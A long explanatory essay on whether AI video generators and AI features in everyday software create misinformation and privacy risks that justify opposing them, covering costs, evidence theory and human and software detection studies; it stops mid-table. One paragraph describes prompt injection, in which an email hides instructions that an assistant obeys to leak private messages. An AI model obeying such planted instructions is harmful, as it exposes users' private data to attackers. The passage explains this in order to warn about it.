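# Do AI-generated media and AI features in everyday software create misinformation and privacy risks that justify opposing their spread?

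## The two worries, and what opposing the spread of AI can mean

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. Companies offer it to the public in two main ways. One is the stand-alone generator, which turns a typed description into an image or a clip. The other is the AI feature, which a company adds to a program people already use for something else, such as an email service or a phone's operating system.

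Critics of image and video generators expect convincing fakes to become common in public life and to cause more trouble as they improve. Critics of AI features in everyday software expect programs that read people's messages, documents and screens to expose what they read. Many people hold both worries and conclude that they should resist the spread of AI, but they mean different things by resisting.

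### Making a video from a sentence

A text-to-video model turns a written description, or prompt, into a short clip. In *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, the manual for one such model, Google advises users to name a subject, an action and a style, and optionally camera movement or lighting. The model turns words in quotation marks into speech. One sample prompt describes two people staring at a cryptic drawing by torchlight while the man murmurs about a secret code, and the finished clip already includes both voices. Generating a clip takes between 11 seconds and, at busy times, six minutes.

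Image-to-video works the same way, except that the user also supplies a picture, which the model uses as the opening frame. The prompt describes what happens next. Users can also give Veo up to three reference images of one person, and the model keeps that person's appearance in the clip. Google runs the results through safety filters and adds a watermark, a signal in the video itself that marks it as AI-generated.

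None of this costs much. Google Cloud priced an earlier version of Gemini Omni Flash, which Google now recommends as its default video model, at $0.10 per second of video. The newest version came out in November 2026, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30 percent price cut. The new price is $0.07 per second at 720p, according to *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (ADSLZone, 2026), so a 15-second clip costs about $1.05. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that users of the Google Vids app can make 15-second clips at no extra charge.

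A Chinese start-up, Sand.ai, charges 15 yuan (roughly two dollars) for 30 seconds of video at 1080p, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). Sand.ai also plans to release the files of its model, MAGI-2, which would make it an open-weight model, one that people can download and run without the maker's control. Few people own a machine large enough to hold MAGI-2, but whoever runs it can decide whether any filter or watermark stays in place.

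Older methods of fakery begin with a genuine recording. Photo editing changes parts of a picture that a camera took. Face-swapping software puts one person's face over another's in existing footage, so the forger first has to find or film someone doing the right thing in the right place. A text-to-video model needs no footage and generates the street, the crowd and the camera shake from a prompt. These methods now overlap, though. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* describes Omni Flash as accepting text, images, audio and video together and replacing elements of a clip on request, which covers much of what photo editors used to do by hand.

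### What counts as misinformation

Most of what these tools can make wouldn't mislead anyone. Another of Google's samples shows tiny surfers riding waves in a bathroom sink. A clip becomes a problem when people mistake it for a record of a real event.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who spreads it knows it is false. Someone who passes on an outdated health claim in good faith spreads misinformation. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive, such as a news story that a government fabricates to sway an election. Baird, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *False and Misleading Information*, an evidence review for the UK Government Office for Science, but they define the terms slightly differently. They limit "misinformation" to content that people share without bad intent, and they define disinformation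 by intent to deceive in one place and by intent to harm in another.

The wider sense of misinformation is easier to apply because, as Baird and colleagues themselves point out, researchers often cannot find out why a person posted something. Intent also changes as content spreads. A forger's video reaches people who believe it and pass it on sincerely, and a joke becomes misinformation once somebody reposts it as news.

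A deepfake is AI-generated media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. For example, users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, a letter to OpenAI from the American consumer group Public Citizen. An AI-generated video of a flood that never happened, with nobody recognisable in it, is not a deepfake in this sense. Some researchers use the word for any AI-generated video, so counts of "deepfakes" in two studies may cover different things.

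Miscaptioned media is genuine footage that someone presents with a false account of what it shows, or of where or when it was filmed. For example, a person might post an old video of a warehouse fire and claim that it shows last night's air raid. The video is unaltered and no AI was involved, so this kind of deception would still exist without video generators.

The worry about fakes also includes false denials of genuine evidence. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes are easy to make, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The advantage gained from such a denial is called the liar's dividend, and it could exist even if hardly any fakes fooled anyone.

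### What an AI feature does with data

AI features in everyday software include short summaries of long email exchanges, shown at the top of the inbox, and assistants in messaging apps that answer questions or draft replies. The model has to read something to be useful, and much of what it reads comes from other people, who never chose the feature and may not know about it.

A short note from Fordham University lists Google's AI overviews, Meta AI, the Copilot button in Microsoft's products and Apple Intelligence as AI features that many people feel they did not ask for and cannot avoid. Whether users can switch off a feature, or keep their data out of it, depends on the company and on where they live.

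Two distinctions are most important in judging a feature of this kind, and people often confuse them. One is where the model runs. On-device processing keeps the data that the feature reads on the user's phone or computer, while cloud processing sends it to the provider's servers, where the model runs. Users of a cloud feature have to trust the provider about how long it keeps the data, which employees can see it, and whether it trains later models on it. On-device processing removes most of those questions, but a thief or malicious software that gets into the machine may still find whatever the feature has stored there.

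The other distinction is between opt-in features, which are off until the user turns them on, and opt-out features, which are on until the user turns them off. A user who has never opened the settings menu has therefore not agreed to any opt-in feature, but the opt-out features have been running from the start.

Where a feature runs is independent of whether it is on by default. A company can ship an on-device feature that is on from the start, or a cloud feature that waits for permission. This is why Microsoft's Recall, which saves pictures of the user's screen on their own computer, raises different questions from Google's Gemini in Gmail, which works on Google's servers.

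Strangers can also hide instructions in text that an AI feature reads, and the feature may wrongly obey them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The danger doesn't depend on the provider's honesty or the user's settings. If an assistant can both read private messages and send information out, an attacker may be able to obtain the messages by sending a carefully worded email.

### Three forms of opposition

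Personal refusal means declining to use a product. In her Straits Times column *The hottest Gen Z tech trend?* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke describes young women who build small computers, or "cyberdecks", from spare parts and deliberately keep AI off them. She links the trend to privacy and argues that people should get to choose what attention and data they give away. Someone can refuse AI this way without wanting others to stop using it.

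Many people do oppose the spread of AI. Tangermann (2026), in *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way*, repeats a remark by Sharon Freystaetter, who left a Silicon Valley job over ethical concerns, that nearly everyone in her immediate circle avoids AI and is "actively against it". Avoiding AI and being against it are separate attitudes, though the same people often hold both.

A boycott falls between them, because it is refusal with a public aim. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) reports on a boycott call by nearly 150 French public figures, including the novelist Annie Ernaux. They objected to the use of artists' work without consent, environmental damage and the loss of secure creative jobs, so their boycott is evidence of opposition to AI but little evidence of worry about misinformation or privacy. Clubic adds that avoiding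 ChatGPT is easy enough, but that refusing AI is much harder now that it is also in search engines, office software, phones and televisions.

Conditional opposition means resisting the spread of a product or technology until its makers or the authorities meet stated conditions. Public Citizen's November 2025 letter about Sora 2 is a clear example, despite its fierce tone. Fortune (2025) reported that the group also sent it to the US Congress. Public Citizen demanded an "immediate, indefinite suspension" of public access. But it also asked for a transparent process before any release, with guarantees against the social risks, and for firm limits that OpenAI would work out with lawyers, civil rights groups and advocates for democracy. A critic who sets terms like these accepts that a safe enough version of the product could exist.

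OpenAI shut down the Sora 2 models and the interface that developers used on September 24, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2*. The timing does not show that the letter contributed to the shutdown. Getting one product withdrawn also does not necessarily slow the spread of a technology, and Google's cheaper and longer clips arrived six weeks later.

General opposition means resisting the spread of the technology itself, whatever safeguards come with it. Minimum Viable Blog's *The case against generative AI* (2026) gives more than fifty reasons to reject language models and image and video generators. They include harmful misinformation, AI companies' alleged disregard for choice and consent, a speculative bubble, and the price of consumer electronics. Someone who opposes AI on all these grounds could still have most of their case left if the argument about fakes failed.

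A person can strongly dislike AI without belonging to any of these camps. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, thinks AI risks terrible harm, but she tells fellow critics that they cannot uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and that regulation can barely affect it. She wants people to adapt to AI without necessarily adopting it.

### The argument in five premises

Critics rarely set out the whole case in order. Put at full strength, it runs like this:

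1. The risk exists: AI-generated media mislead people, or AI features expose private data, often enough or badly enough to matter.
2. The risk grows as the technology gets better and more people use it.
3. The risk adds to what existed before, so that people are worse off than they would be with only the older kinds of deception and data collection.
4. Milder measures, such as content labels, laws and off switches, do not contain it.
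5. What remains of the risk outweighs the benefits.

Therefore people should oppose the spread of the technology.

Public Citizen's letter covers most of this. The group described harms, argued that OpenAI's safeguards had failed, and granted that Sora 2 had "some social utility" but judged the damage to shared standards of evidence far greater. It did not compare Sora 2 with older ways of deceiving people. It wrote of a "further erosion" of visual facts but did not say how much Sora 2 added.

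The premises call for different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another. For the premise that the risk exists, an experiment can show that people fail to recognise a fake, or that seeing one changes what they believe, but only under the conditions of the experiment. A count of what fact-checkers find gives some indication of how much is in circulation, but not of whether anyone believed it. A case report from an election or a fraud shows that something happened at least once. For AI features, the evidence comes from product documentation (what the software collects and where it sends it), security tests (what an attacker could extract) and records of leaks.

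A single measurement, however alarming, cannot show that the harm from fakes is growing. That requires a theory of why better fakes should mislead more people, and measurements at different levels of quality or at different times. The growth could also stall if forgers already have all the convincing material they can use, since sharper video would then help them little.

The claim that AI adds to older risks needs a comparison with what happens without it. For fakes, the natural comparison is with miscaptioned media and ordinary editing, since someone who posted an AI-generated image of an explosion might otherwise have posted an old photo of a real one. For AI features, the comparison is with the data that email services, browsers and operating systems already collected. An email provider that stores all of a user's mail already has access to its contents before it adds AI summaries, though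 it may then use those contents in new ways.

Trials of labels, watermarks, laws and settings provide evidence on whether measures milder than opposition work. A failed trial shows that one measure failed in one form, not that every milder measure would fail. Surveys and usage records can help measure the benefits by showing how much people want these tools and whether they switch them off, but deciding how to weigh one person's convenience against another person's humiliation in a deepfake requires a moral argument.

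Not all three forms of opposition need all five premises. Someone who turns off an inbox summary needs only a plausible risk to their own data and little use for the summary; whether the risk is new or growing hardly matters. Supporters of conditional opposition have to show that present safeguards fail to contain a real risk and that their conditions would help if met. General opposition needs all five premises, with the fourth in its strongest form, because a measure that would work if governments or companies adopted it is a reason to demand that measure rather than to oppose AI's spread.

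All five together show that less of the technology would be better, but not that opposing it would lead to less of it, which is the gap Cecile points to. If thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model, opposing it may well not reduce its use.

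## Theory: would better fakes mean more misinformation?

Whether better generators increase the risk of misinformation depends on how forgers, viewers and platforms behave, and researchers disagree about all three.

### Why better fakes should mislead more people

The argument that better fakes would mean more misinformation starts with cost. A convincing fake video used to require an effects studio or a patient editor, but a 15-second clip now costs about a dollar. At that price, people will make more fakes, including people who could never have afforded to before. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar argument in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* He wrote that generative AI had opened sophisticated tools to everybody. He was certain that fakes would affect the election, though he admitted that nobody knew by how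 much.

Fakes can also become more realistic. The philosopher Regina Rini (2020) noted in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that many deepfakes of the time had blurred jawlines and slightly unnatural blinking. A better model removes those clues, so some people who would have rejected the old fake will accept the new one. The effects of quantity and realism multiply. If forgers make ten times as many fakes and each one fools twice as large a share of its viewers, twenty times as many people are misled, provided that each fake still finds as many viewers as before.

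The last part of the argument doesn't need anyone to fall for a fake. As convincing fakes become common, genuine video proves less.

### How much a video proves

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that videos will carry less information once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) makes this idea precise using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals. In this account, a signal carries information about an event if it is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it did not, and it carries more information the further apart those two probabilities are.

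Fallis draws a comparison with snakes, which Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*. A coral snake's coloured bands are good evidence that it is venomous. But some harmless king snakes have almost the same bands, and the more of these king snakes there are in an area, the less a predator can learn from seeing the bands.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A rumour says that a minister took a bribe in a hotel lobby, and a voter gives it a 10% chance of being true. If the bribe happened, there is a probability of 0.5 that a video of it would come out. If it did not happen, there is a probability of only 0.001 that somebody would have produced a convincing fake. After seeing a video, the voter should compare the two ways it could have come about:

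- The bribe happened and someone filmed it: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- The bribe did not happen and someone faked it: 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009

The first makes up about 98% of the total, so the voter can be nearly sure the rumour is true. If fakes become easy to make and the probability of one rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the second figure becomes 0.09, and the voter's confidence in the rumour should be only about 36%. The video is still evidence, because that confidence was 10% without it, but the rumour is more likely to be false than true.

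Suppose there are 1,000 rumours like this one, of which 100 are true, and 50 of the true ones come with a genuine video. When fakes are hard to make, about one of the false rumours also comes with a video. When they are easy to make, 90 do. Viewers who still trust video will then believe 90 false stories. Viewers who stop treating any of the 140 videos as proof are not misinformed in the strict sense, but they lose the evidence in the 50 genuine ones. Warning people about fakes may simply move them from the first group to the second.

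The probability of a fake also depends on motive as well as software. Harris points out that film studios could produce convincing false footage long before deepfakes, and that people worry more about a fake of a politician using a slur than one of the same politician saying a platitude. On his view, the damage depends on how likely a fake of that kind is to exist. Easy access to generators should therefore considerably weaken video evidence of scandals and atrocities, but barely affect video of a minister opening a bridge.

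### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini worries about speakers as much as viewers. Most people learn about public events from other people, and they can usually rely on what they hear because liars and fools get a bad reputation. Recordings support this arrangement, which is why she calls them an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes they correct the record directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until the release of a tape in which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry.

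Recordings also deter false accounts when nobody plays them. Anyone who describes a public event knows that a bystander may have filmed it, so even someone who isn't especially honest has a reason to be careful. Rini thinks this deterrent matters more than the dramatic corrections.

She expects deepfakes to wear it down through a series of "backstop crises", unresolvable public disputes over whether a damaging recording is real. A politician may escape blame in any one of them, which is the liar's dividend. She is more worried that after several such disputes people will treat recordings like paintings, trusting them only as much as they trust whoever made them. Speakers would then have less to fear from cameras and would lie more. If she is right, better fakes would lead to more ordinary spoken misinformation, even if no fake fooled anyone.

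Rini argues that video is the reason Photoshop hasn't caused anything like this in the decades it has existed. When a photo looks suspicious, people ask to see the footage, but they have no stronger kind of record to ask for when they doubt the footage. In Rini's example, a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager in 2016, of grabbing her arm. The campaign said no camera had caught it, and journalists then found two videos from different angles. The second angle was persuasive because nobody could have faked a matching pair of clips overnight.

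Rini describes her predictions as speculative and somewhat vague. She offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't estimate how many crises it would take or how much more people would lie.

### Why production may not be the bottleneck

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an early statement of the opposing case, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears of AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation were overblown. Fact-checkers later found far fewer AI fakes in the 2024 elections than many people had predicted. Simon and Altay (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, written after those elections.

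The first argument is that people have limited attention, and a falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it. A generator lowers the cost of producing a video but not the cost of reaching viewers. During an election, voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so extra clips mostly compete with those messages.

Demand also limits the effect. Simon and Altay cite research showing that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a small group who seek it out. People who dislike vaccines, for instance, are much more likely to visit websites that attack them. That audience already has more material than it can use, so Simon and Altay see no shortage for new material to fill.

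Forgers also don't seem to need better pictures. Miscaptioned media, slowed-down footage, or a flat lie will often do. Simon and Altay cite a review of AI use in elections by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who concluded that the deceptive material would have been cheap to replicate without AI. Sorell (2022) similarly argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that whether people believe a false image does not necessarily depend on its technical quality.

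Simon and Altay argue that who shares a video matters more than how good it looks. A shaky phone video that the BBC chooses to broadcast will have more impact than a beautiful one from an ordinary social media user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. This can undo the damage in the bribery example. Suppose a broadcaster airs every genuine video but only one fake in a hundred. The probability that a false rumour is backed by a broadcast video falls from 0.1 to 0.001, and a viewer who sees the video on that channel can again be 98% sure that the rumour is true.

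Courts already work somewhat like this, if Cheng (2026) is right that legal proof rests on trust in the sources of evidence. But Cheng asks what happens in a polarised society when the people judging the facts distrust some of those sources. Broadcasters face the same problem, because a broadcaster's checks restore confidence only among viewers who trust it.

Finally, Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If well-funded professional campaigns achieve so little, an anonymous forger with a video generator probably won't do better.

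*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) answers Fallis directly. It accepts that deepfakes may increase the number of false signals but denies that the whole signalling system must therefore fail. Animals keep responding to signals that others fake, provided that they benefit on average from trusting them. A pollinator loses little by landing on an empty flower, so it can benefit from visiting flowers even when most are empty. If the empty flowers ate insects, a few could be enough to put pollinators off. Shared interests, the difficulty of faking and the punishment of cheats also help to keep signals honest.

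The dispute is then about how much harm a mistake does. Someone who wrongly believes in a video of a dancing dog loses little, like the pollinator at the empty flower, while someone who wrongly believes in a video of a massacre may do something terrible. Generators also weaken one of the safeguards, because they remove most of the money and effort needed to make a fake. Preventing deception then depends more on punishment and shared interests, and neither does much to restrain someone posting anonymously from another country.

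### How well each side answers the other

The persuasion experiments are strong evidence, but mainly about votes and political attitudes. Simon and Altay report that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs while hardly changing how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Fakes can presumably also change beliefs without changing votes. The experiments therefore leave open the possibility that fakes mislead many people about the world without affecting how they vote, which would still count as misinformation.

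Simon and Altay can cite a review covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and that their usual mistake is to doubt true news. These findings ease the worry that people are gullible, but they also suggest that people are already inclined towards the excessive distrust that Rini fears.

The argument from sources is weaker for feeds that pick clips by expected engagement, because a stranger's video can reach millions of people there without the stranger paying for distribution. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* says that hardly anyone sees most false stories, but that AI could make misinformation more pervasive and more persuasive. If one clip in 10,000 goes viral (another invented number), a forger who can make 100,000 clips should expect ten viral ones, while a forger who can make only ten clips will probably get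 none.

Simon and Altay would reply that each popular fake takes attention from something else, and that most people still rely on a few sources they trust for news. The first reply is correct but incomplete, because the effect depends on what the fake displaces. People see no more misinformation than before if it replaces a miscaptioned photo, but they see more if it replaces a news report or a cooking video.

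The second reply assumes that viewers notice where a clip comes from, but they can't judge a clip by its source if they have forgotten the source. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, the writer could not remember where the two fakes had first appeared, never saw a correction of either, and thought the effect was small but not zero. This is one person's experience, but it describes an ordinary way of using a feed.

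Judging by source can go wrong even when people do it carefully. Rini recounts how Arthur Conan Doyle vouched in 1920 for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians saw no signs of faking but refused to certify the pictures. Conan Doyle was reassured partly by what he had heard of one girl's "frank nature". Sixty years later the women admitted that they had posed drawings on cardboard. Still, trust in photography survived the hoax. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, uses the history of photographic manipulation to argue that deepfakes are less novel than people think, and that they look much less worrying once one recognises how far social norms support trust in recordings.

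Some harms don't depend on getting many people's attention. A fraudster who imitates a relative's voice only has to deceive one person. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* says that even a small number of fakes could matter if they appear at the last minute and are difficult to debunk. Simon and Altay accept that AI content might have more influence where little other information is available, and that the quality of a fake matters more in a criminal case than in a campaign. Their argument is about elections in democracies and shouldn't be extended to fraud or sexual humiliation. Rini quotes a Reddit user who asked for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and said that everyone would know it was fake but his reputation would be ruined anyway.

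Personalised content helps the pessimists' case less than it first appears to. A model can write a different message for every voter, and researchers have shown that models can guess where people live and what they do from their Reddit posts. But in experiments that Simon and Altay cite, political messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were not statistically more persuasive than its generic ones. The sender also has to obtain data on each voter and pay to reach them. Conversations with chatbots have changed minds more, including about conspiracy theories, though the participants were paid to take part and the chatbots seem to have succeeded largely by giving accurate facts. None of these studies directly tested personalised video.

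### Arguments from 2023 to 2025 and the generators of 2026

Most of the sceptical case never depended on AI generators producing poor fakes. Attention is as scarce as it was in 2023, false captions still take almost no effort to write, and a more realistic picture doesn't make an unknown account more trustworthy. Simon and Altay explicitly said they expected social safeguards such as reputation to hold even when anyone could make lifelike content at scale.

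Other parts of the argument are dated. One is the suggestion that high-resolution video can look too polished to feel authentic, since a forger can now ask for wobbly phone footage. The Lewandowski case is another, since reference images of the kind Veo accepts bring a fake second angle much closer to what an amateur could make in an evening. The technical conditions that Rini imagined in 2020 now largely exist, but that doesn't show that the social collapse will follow.

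Simon and Altay thought the election evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects but left room for subtler ones. That evidence also covers only the tools of 2024, so it can't show what happens when a clip with generated dialogue costs a dollar to make.

### What would tell the two sides apart

The two sides' predictions can be tested by measuring how often people see false content of any kind, before and after AI video becomes much cheaper or much better. Counting only the fakes would not settle the question, because both sides expect more of them. If total exposure rises, a limited supply of fakes was keeping misinformation down. If it stays level while AI-generated clips replace miscaptioned ones, Simon and Altay are right that demand is the limit.

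Experimenters can test the effect of realism by showing people crude and polished versions of the same false story from the same source. The pessimists' case requires that people believe the polished version more, and that the difference persists outside the laboratory. Showing the same clip from different sources would test the other side's main assumption, particularly if participants come across the clip while scrolling and aren't asked to judge it.

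Testing the arguments of Fallis and Rini requires a different kind of measurement, one that tracks over years how much people believe genuine recordings. Simon and Altay expect people to become choosier and rely more on outlets they trust. If people also come to doubt footage from those outlets, and public figures get away with denying authentic recordings more often, recordings are becoming less reliable as a backstop.

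## Experiments on whether people and software can spot AI-generated media

Those who argue that better generators will mislead more people assume that viewers find better fakes harder to recognise. Researchers usually test this by showing people a mix of genuine and AI-generated clips and asking which are which.

### How well people did on DF26

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most current tests. Its 271 genuine clips and 2,420 fakes each show one person talking to a camera, speaking at a podium or sitting in a studio, the kind of video a forger would need to fake a public statement. An AI model described the scene in each genuine clip, and seven video generators made fakes from the descriptions. The three open-weight generators also made image-to-video fakes, starting from the first frame of the genuine clip. The paper calls all the fakes deepfakes, though about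 two-thirds were made from text alone and do not depict a specific real person.

The viewers were an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session they watched 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, and could replay each one up to ten times. Only a third of the clips came from DF26. The rest came from CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, two collections whose fakes mostly rely on older methods such as face-swapping.

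People identified 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. They recognised genuine clips about equally well in all three sets (76.0%, 75.5% and 72.8%). Since the same people saw all three sets under the same conditions, this is good evidence that the new DF26 fakes were harder to spot on average.

Shykula and colleagues describe the viewers' hit rate, the share of fake clips they judged fake, as "barely above chance" at 52.6%. This is misleading because the viewers' false alarm rate, the share of genuine clips they wrongly judged fake, was only 24%. People who are guessing call fake and genuine clips fake equally often, so the hit rate expected from guessing here was 24%, not 50%.

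Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d-prime of zero means people can't tell fake from genuine at all. D-prime is 0.07 − (−0.71), or about 0.8, for DF26, about 1.35 for CelebDF++, and about 1.1 for DeepSpeak v2.

If the usual assumptions behind d-prime hold, a viewer shown one genuine clip and one fake side by side would pick out the fake about 83% of the time with CelebDF++ and 71% of the time with DF26, compared with 50% by guessing. The newer fakes in DF26 were therefore much harder to spot, but people still did better than chance.

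### Better-looking fakes were not always harder to spot

Results in DF26 varied widely around the average, depending on the generator. The table gives the share of each generator's fakes that people caught, along with its rating from Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks generators by which clips people prefer.

| Generator | Availability | Rating | Caught, made from text | Caught, made from an image |
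|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Commercial | 1,221 | 76.5% | – |
| Veo 3.1 | Commercial | 1,213 | 47.5% | – |
| Kling 3.0 | Commercial | 1,212 | 58.5% | – |
| Wan 2.6 | Commercial | 1,185 | 75.2% | – |
| LTX 2.3 | Open-weight | 1,120 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | Open-weight | 1,106 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Open-weight | 1,016 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

The hardest fakes came from an open-weight model, LTX 2.3, working from a genuine first frame. People called 25.2% of these fake, which is almost exactly how often they called genuine clips fake, so they really were guessing. Each figure rests on only about 100 to 130 judgments, so differences of a few points mean little. (The underlying counts also give an overall hit rate of 51.1%, slightly below the 52.6% that the paper reports.)

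The ratings did not predict which fakes would deceive people. Grok Imagine had the highest rating, but its clips were the easiest to spot, while HunyuanVideo had the lowest and its clips fooled people more than half the time. Perhaps the polish that people like in a clip does not make it pass for an ordinary recording.

People also missed most of the fakes made with some methods that predate the current generators. They caught only 43.5% of those made with InSwapper, a face-swapping program, and 45.3% of those made with LatentSync, which changes lip movements. The older collections were easier on average partly because they also included crude fakes that people nearly always caught.

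The ranking of generators also changes with the subject of the video. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used footage of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine generators each continued the scene from a genuine first frame, and twenty reviewers judged the clips without sound. They caught 60.3% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22.8% of the real clips. This time the commercial generators were harder to spot, with an average hit rate of 52.9% against 68.6% for the open-weight ones. Reviewers caught 67.5% of the clips from Wan 2.2, twice the share that viewers caught when it animated a person talking. Generating a crowd or a flood may leave more room for error than generating a single seated person.

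In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 participants caught 79% of the fake clips that an earlier LTX model made from images, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 made from text. Each figure covers six clips, so the choice of clips may explain much of the gap.

Averages also understate what a careful forger can do, because a forger can make many clips and post only the best one. Liang and colleagues showed the clips that had fooled every reviewer so far to more reviewers, and 633 of about 16,000 fakes, or one in 25, fooled all five people who saw them. If each clip costs a dollar, a forger could expect to spend about $25 to get one that does this.

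### Software that learned from older fakes

Detection software gives each clip a score for how likely it is to be fake. Researchers often grade the software by AUROC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC below 50% means that the software tends to give genuine clips higher scores than fakes.

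Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors whose developers had trained them on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detector that did best on CelebDF++ fell from an AUROC of 94.3% on that dataset to 49.8% on DF26. The one that did best on DF26 fell from 89.9% to 69.7%. AUROC measures the same thing as the side-by-side comparison above, so people, at about 71%, were roughly level with the best detector's 69.7%.

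Much of this failure came from outdated training. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on podium videos from a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUROC on fakes from Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, even though it had not been trained on any Veo videos. However, it did not get better at detecting fakes from Kling 3.0, and retraining it on LTX 2.3 videos instead made it slightly worse on average. In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) report that face-based detectors similarly lost 13 to 55 points of AUROC on videos from newer open-weight generators. Retraining closed the gap, but the detectors then did worse on older fakes.

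Software can also find traces that people can't see. Three of the detectors scored between 79% and 84% on the LTX 2.3 clips, where viewers had done no better than guessing. But these traces may not survive ordinary sharing. Liang and colleagues recompressed their clips, halved the resolution, lowered the frame rate and added an invented news badge, which is roughly what might happen to a video shared on social media. AI models specially trained to spot generated video caught 46.0% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% afterwards. Adding only the badge to recompressed clips cut the detection rate from 29.9% to 14.0%.

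Liang and colleagues also tested directly whether higher quality makes fakes harder for software to detect, and found that it does in some respects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, was less likely to catch clips that stayed faithful to their starting image and kept people and backgrounds consistent. A clip's attractiveness and sharpness had no clear effect on Gemini's detection, though sharpness did affect the conventional detectors. Watermark checks don't depend on these qualities, but they work only if the generator adds a watermark.

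### Why the Florida study sounds more hopeful

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at the University of Florida, reported in *Is this real?* In one experiment, 2,203 students rated 200 still photographs of faces, half of them artificial. The students did no better than chance, calling 31% of the artificial faces and 33% of the real ones fake. One software detector was 97% accurate.

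In the other experiment, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking. This time the students did better than the software: they were right 63% of the time, compared with 49% and 39% for the two detectors. According to the University of Florida's press release, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, people "outperform AI in detecting deepfake videos".

The human results are almost identical to those in DF26, even though the two studies seem to contradict each other. The Florida students correctly identified 50% of the fake videos and 75% of the genuine ones, compared with 52.6% and 76.0% for the DF26 volunteers. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues called their students' ability "fairly good" because they considered both kinds of video together, while Shykula and colleagues considered only the fakes and gave a much more negative description.

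The two studies disagree about software, mostly because their fakes differ in age and type. The Florida videos came from a 2020 collection made largely by face-swapping. The two video detectors dated from 2018 and 2019, and the researchers chose ones that had not been trained on this collection. Their poor results are weak evidence of how a detector updated for these fakes would perform. The still faces came from StyleGAN2, an older kind of generator that leaves a pattern the 97% detector was good at finding. None of the Florida fakes came from a text-to-video model, so the study doesn't show how well people can spot videos made by one.

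People's advantage on face-swaps holds up in a broader comparison. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home with their own devices, people were right 78% of the time and detectors 54%. People's mistakes were mostly missed fakes, while the detectors' were mostly genuine videos flagged as fake.

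Combining several people's judgments of the same video raised accuracy to 93%, which suggests that a group of independent viewers can detect face-swaps much better than individuals can. In a comment section, however, people see each other's answers and may copy the same mistake.

### Comparing new tests with old ones

Studies had already found that people were poor at detecting AI-generated media before the current generators appeared. Shykula and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which covered 56 studies and put people's accuracy near chance. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,276 people on images, audio and video in a format that resembled a social media feed. They were right 51.2% of the time, and people who said they knew a lot about synthetic media did no better than those who knew nothing about it.

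This table sets the main results side by side. The d-prime values follow from the two rates, so they are approximate.

| Test | Fakes | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
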